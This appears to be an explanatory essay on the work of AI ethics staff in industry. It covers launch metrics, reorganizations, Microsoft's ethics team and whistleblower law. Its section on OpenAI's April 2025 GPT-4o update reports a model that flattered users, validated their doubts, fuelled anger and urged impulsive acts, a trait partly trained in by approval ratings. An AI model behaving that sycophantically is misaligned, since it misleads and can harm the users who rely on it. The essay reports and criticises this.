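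Their worry about making every platform collect demographic data is harder to resolve. To compare how a product treats people of different races, a company has to know or estimate its users' race. Users would have to trust every platform not to leak the information or exploit it for advertising. But without it, a company may never discover that its product works badly for one group. It could ask a sample of volunteers, but the people with the most to fear might prefer not to answer.

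Without a legal standard, however, the uncertainty that Sienna described remains, and one person often has to settle difficult questions alone. These include whether to release a useful model that is less accurate for some groups and so benefits them less, and how to share attention fairly between groups when an algorithm decides which posts to promote. Khan, who had worked at a large technology company for many years, said the field still had to define "what it means for something to be socially beneficial".

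A legal standard doesn't have to be a single number. In the discrimination law that Watkins and colleagues describe, a case starts with a statistical comparison that varies with the circumstances. The company can then try to justify its practice. In lending, regulators may also ask for evidence that any less discriminatory model would fail to meet the business's needs. Rules like these would let an ethics worker insist on a comparison and a written justification. Following them is expensive and requires legal expertise, and an engineer could not use them to determine whether 84% is enough.

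### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI had an update ready for GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out each model before launch, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

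OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic model update on April 25. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and described the launch as "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure. Four employees said that users in an A/B test were more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI chose.

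The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that no one had explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. If the employees are right, the company overrode a clearer warning than it admitted.

The decision fits Ali's claim about the burden of proof, because favorable numbers outweighed a concern that the testers couldn't quantify. Performance also influenced the withdrawal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back only to a version from March, which was also too flattering, because it didn't want to lose gains in math, science and coding.

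OpenAI's use of metrics went beyond what Ali's participants described. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and it believes this probably helped make the model too agreeable. It then counted users' approval as a reason to launch.

The case fits less well in other respects. The testers were experienced model designers rather than ethics workers, and OpenAI had made their checks a regular part of its reviews. Sycophancy could also be measured, and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had no such test in its launch process, so an ethics metric might have prevented this launch. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after loud complaints from users, without waiting for proof that this would save money.

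Afterwards OpenAI promised that "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" of problems such as deception would be enough to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. This was the opposite of the rule James's team had faced. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement OpenAI published earlier that week, had also promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which is still a measure of what users like.

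OpenAI still had growth targets. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The goal gave staff a reason to favor a model that people would come back to, though it doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise.

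## Reorganizations and the personal risk of speaking up

Ethics workers who can't order anyone to fix a product spend much of their day earning other people's goodwill. Dave found out who influenced a team before he presented his results. Kate learned each company's jargon and talked to engineers about better products rather than ethics. Ayesha limited her requests to engineers. She told Ali and colleagues that she was supposed to contact the engineers, "but you can't ping them too much", because a good partner took up little of their time.

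Some people still became defensive, or acknowledged a criticism but said they wouldn't act on it. Others called ethics "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand all the work to the ethics worker. That rarely helped when only the product team understood the model well enough to change it.

Contacts like these take time to build and are easy to lose. Suppose an ethics worker spends six months learning which engineer will rerun a test as a favor and which manager wants to see results first. If the company then moves both of them to another product, she has to start again, even though nobody lost their job and the company's AI principles haven't changed.

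### Agile development and constant reorganization

A reorganization changes which teams exist, who belongs to them, or whom they report to. Unlike in a layoff, people keep their jobs, so colleagues can still ask the engineer who knows why an earlier fix failed. If a company closes its ethics team but moves every member to another role, it keeps their expertise, but reviewing products may no longer be anyone's job.

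Ali and colleagues link reorganizations to Agile development, a popular way of managing software projects. Developers divide a product into small tasks, release new versions quickly and change direction often. If priorities keep changing, managers have a reason to keep moving people to the most important work. Agile development doesn't require this, since a team can change its tasks every two weeks and keep the same members.

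James, the doctoral student who interned at a large technology company, thought its leaders treated staff much as they treated the platform. He said they ran "constant A/B tests on your personnel and your corporate structure" and kept any change that seemed to improve the metrics a little. He had three bosses in three months, so he couldn't get information that would have helped him do his job and avoid repeating projects that others had already tried. A company that judges a new structure by its metrics is unlikely to notice this problem, because the metrics don't measure lost knowledge.

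Several participants mentioned frequent reorganizations, and some said that product teams also found them stressful. But the detailed evidence comes mainly from James, who, as an intern, had few long-standing relationships to lose. His account shows that reorganizations can cut people off from knowledge. The researchers seem to have inferred that reorganizations also break the relationships ethics workers depend on. Ali and colleagues present this as a finding in the paper's abstract and introduction and in their policy brief, but when they set out the evidence in the paper, they say only that it "could" happen.

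Reorganization is the least supported of the three barriers. Many participants described their own experience of launch pressure and metrics, but the paper contains no example of a fix that failed because of a reorganization. In their review, Deng and colleagues group the field's persistent problems under training, organizational support, poorly fitting tools and work with outsiders, and do not list reorganization.

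### Microsoft's ethics and society team

A reorganization might even help if it moves ethics workers into the teams they had been trying to influence. Microsoft made this argument when it broke up its ethics and society team. The technology newsletter Platformer reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (March 2023) that the team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, and the ethics and society team showed product designers how to apply them.

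In October 2022 a reorganization reduced the team to about seven people, with most of the others transferred elsewhere in Microsoft. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that the chief executive and chief technology officer wanted OpenAI's latest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused. He said the team wasn't going away but "evolving", with more of its work moving into product teams. The remaining members found they were too few to carry out their plans. In March 2023, during company-wide layoffs of 10,000 people, Microsoft closed the team.

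Microsoft gave its own account that May, in a post by Natasha Crampton, who led the Office of Responsible AI. She wrote that a single team could not have met the company's objectives, and that Microsoft had instead placed specialists throughout the business, as it had for privacy, security and accessibility. Former members of the ethics team had joined user research and design teams. Nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. A year later, The Star's *Microsoft boosts responsible AI team from 350 to 400 personnel* (2024) reported that the total had reached 400, with more than half working on it full time. Some of the additional people already worked at Microsoft.

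An ethics worker embedded in a design team hears about a product while it is still an idea, and she doesn't have to find out who has influence there. But she may now report to a manager who wants the product launched on time, and she has fewer colleagues to back her if she objects.

The old arrangement hadn't given the ethics team much power either. In 2022 its researchers warned that Bing Image Creator, which produces pictures from written descriptions, could imitate a named artist's style almost perfectly. They suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking those names. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

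Judging whether embedding helped would require comparing the changes that ethics workers achieved before and after the move. Staff numbers don't measure those changes, and neither do the review counts in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). The counts do show that formal review is now routine at Microsoft. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI features or products before release.

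The case supports Ali's argument about launches more strongly. Montgomery said people were moved because of pressure to release products quickly, so the launch schedule partly caused this reorganization. A company under the same pressure could have weakened its ethics team by ignoring it, without reorganizing.

### Who carries the risk

When ethics work depends on personal influence, the person who objects to a product takes the blame for the delay. Ali and colleagues call this the individualization of risk. The company benefits if an ethics worker catches a problem, but her promotion probably depends on launches and metrics. Sam said being "very loud about putting more brakes on it was a risky thing to do", because the process didn't provide for it and she had to appeal to leaders.

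Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected that if a problem emerged near or after a launch, he would be the one to see it and would have to become a whistleblower. He realized that "there were really no protections in place for me". Nobody acknowledged how stressful this was. He also said that the people who have to tell a team to cancel a product are often too junior to make that decision.

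These are first-hand accounts of fear and stress. The researchers don't report that any participant lost a job or a promotion for raising a problem, though people who had suffered retaliation may have been among those who declined interviews on legal advice. Fear also has effects without retaliation. Dave's employer hadn't punished him, but he left before the situation he dreaded arose, and the company lost the founder of its ethics program.

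The researchers reasonably infer that the risk falls on individuals because companies lack a formal process. If a company requires a fairness review before launch, a reviewer who reports a serious fault is doing her job, but without such a rule the same report looks like a personal objection. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) cites earlier research in which people thought that raising fairness problems could harm their careers, but that checklists could empower them to do it. However, a rule protects the reviewer only if her managers support her when she applies it.

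Many of Ali's participants said that people from marginalized groups were more likely to face these pressures. Ayesha, who is Black, said the people most invested in the work often came from these groups, and that it "hits differently" for someone who has experienced discrimination. She often felt she had to speak up when she thought something terrible was happening anywhere in the company. Some of the hostility she met in professional settings reminded her of white supremacist threads on Reddit, but she felt she had to answer it diplomatically. Ali and her co-authors infer from accounts like hers that exhaustion or retaliation could drive such workers out of their companies.

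Widder's interviews with 75 researchers, developers, open source contributors and activists between 2021 and 2023 offer some independent support. Participants often described ethics paperwork as a chore. One machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, once worked out how to complete the steps required for a release, and her colleagues gave her the task every time after that. Widder also found that people took ethical concerns backed by numbers more seriously than those based on personal experience, which fits Ayesha's account. But neither study compares the careers of people from different groups who raised similar concerns, so the size of the added risk is unknown.

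Participants also pointed to Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had set conditions for staying and it had accepted her resignation. Most participants presumably knew of the case only from the news, so their references to it are evidence of what they feared but weak evidence of how their own employers behaved.

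### Whether the work still depends on individuals

Ali's paper appeared in 2023, and companies have since created more formal roles and rules. The broadest survey of that change is the August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues. They read 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. About 80% included participants from the United States.

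More than 120 of the 161 mentioned that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Teams were understaffed and had to fit their evaluations into other teams' budgets and deadlines. Many people worked beyond their formal roles, which contributed to burnout.

The problem persisted as the field grew. Of the 161 studies, 107 appeared in 2023 or later. More than 120 studies mentioned low priority, so even if all 54 earlier studies did, at least 67 of the later ones did too.

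Deng and his colleagues nevertheless found a clear change in how companies organize the work. In the earlier studies, the work usually began with individual advocates, and many developers had never tested a model for fairness. Studies published since 2023 describe specialist jobs, routine fairness tests, steering committees, internal audits and mandatory checklists. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they reported that the field had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Companies can make these changes and still give the work low priority, for example by hiring a fairness specialist but giving her only two days to evaluate a product.

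The review by Deng and his colleagues includes Ali's paper and cites it, with two others, as evidence that jobs in design, policy and work with users are often insecure. The review is therefore not entirely independent of her findings, but removing one paper from more than 120 would change little. A larger limitation is that the figure counts studies that mention a problem, so it doesn't measure what share of companies have it. Several studies may also have recruited people from the same few firms.

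Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that met the review's criteria. They might be inclined to see progress in an industry that employs many of them, although their most prominent finding is unflattering to it. They stopped collecting papers in August 2025, so the review misses more than a year of rapid change. Most of the studies are about older kinds of machine learning, and the reviewers call for research inside laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

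Interviews may also make formal procedures look more effective than they are. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organization. Three of the later reviewers took part. A committed governance team had written templates, instructions and training modules, but responsible AI came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings that team attended. One data scientist skipped the fairness section of a template, and another team filled in its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. Despite the formal procedures, responsible AI work still depended on the few people who cared about it.

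The same researchers tested a way to persuade the rest, using AI to write short stories about severe and surprising harms that a practitioner's own product might cause. In an experiment with 29 practitioners, those who read these stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary stories, and found more kinds of harm. Some persuasion may therefore be possible without personal relationships like those Dave and Ayesha built. But the experiment measured only time spent and harms identified, and a product team may identify a harm and still decide not to fix it.

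### Whistleblower protection and collective action

In their policy brief, Ali and colleagues call on companies and governments to adopt stronger protections for whistleblowers. Whistleblower laws generally protect people who report illegal conduct, which leaves out many ethical problems. These laws may protect an employee who reports that hiring software illegally discriminates against women, but may not protect one who reports that a speech recognition product fails for people with certain accents, if no law forbids selling it.

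The same gap affects people who warn of more extreme dangers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter. They objected that the risks they feared were not yet illegal and that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking.

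California addressed part of this gap in SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of these models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that legislators narrowed eligibility in late amendments.

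Most of the people Ali interviewed would gain little from SB 53. They worried about biased or harmful products, which rarely threaten 50 lives at once, and many worked at companies that may not develop the advanced models the law covers. The law would be more useful to someone at an AI laboratory who evaluates whether a model could help build a weapon.

Even a protected employee may struggle to prove why she lost her job. Sayidali and colleagues, who advocate a stronger federal law, report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider can't tell from the timing alone which account is right.

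Federal protection designed for AI workers was still only a proposal in August 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that attempts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in September and that Republican senators blocked the fast-tracking of two safety bills. AI proposals from three other senators had no timetable for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). A new federal law could also remove protection. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws, possibly including SB 53's whistleblower rules.

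Ali and colleagues also warn against relying on individuals at all, and put more hope in structural reform and collective action. A company can dismiss one critic more easily than several hundred. In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) examine 25 publicly reported collective actions over AI between 2010 and 2020. Workers took these actions when they disagreed with managers about whether something was a harm or what to do about it. British Uber drivers, for example, had complained individually that an algorithm had unfairly fired them, but the company did not accept that they had been harmed. They then sued jointly in the Netherlands, presenting more than 1,000 cases.

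Ten of the 25 actions were protests against specific contracts, including a petition by Microsoft employees against bidding for a military computing project. A contract gives people across a company something definite to oppose, but few will sign a petition to relabel a dataset or delay one feature by two weeks, the sorts of changes Ali's participants usually wanted.
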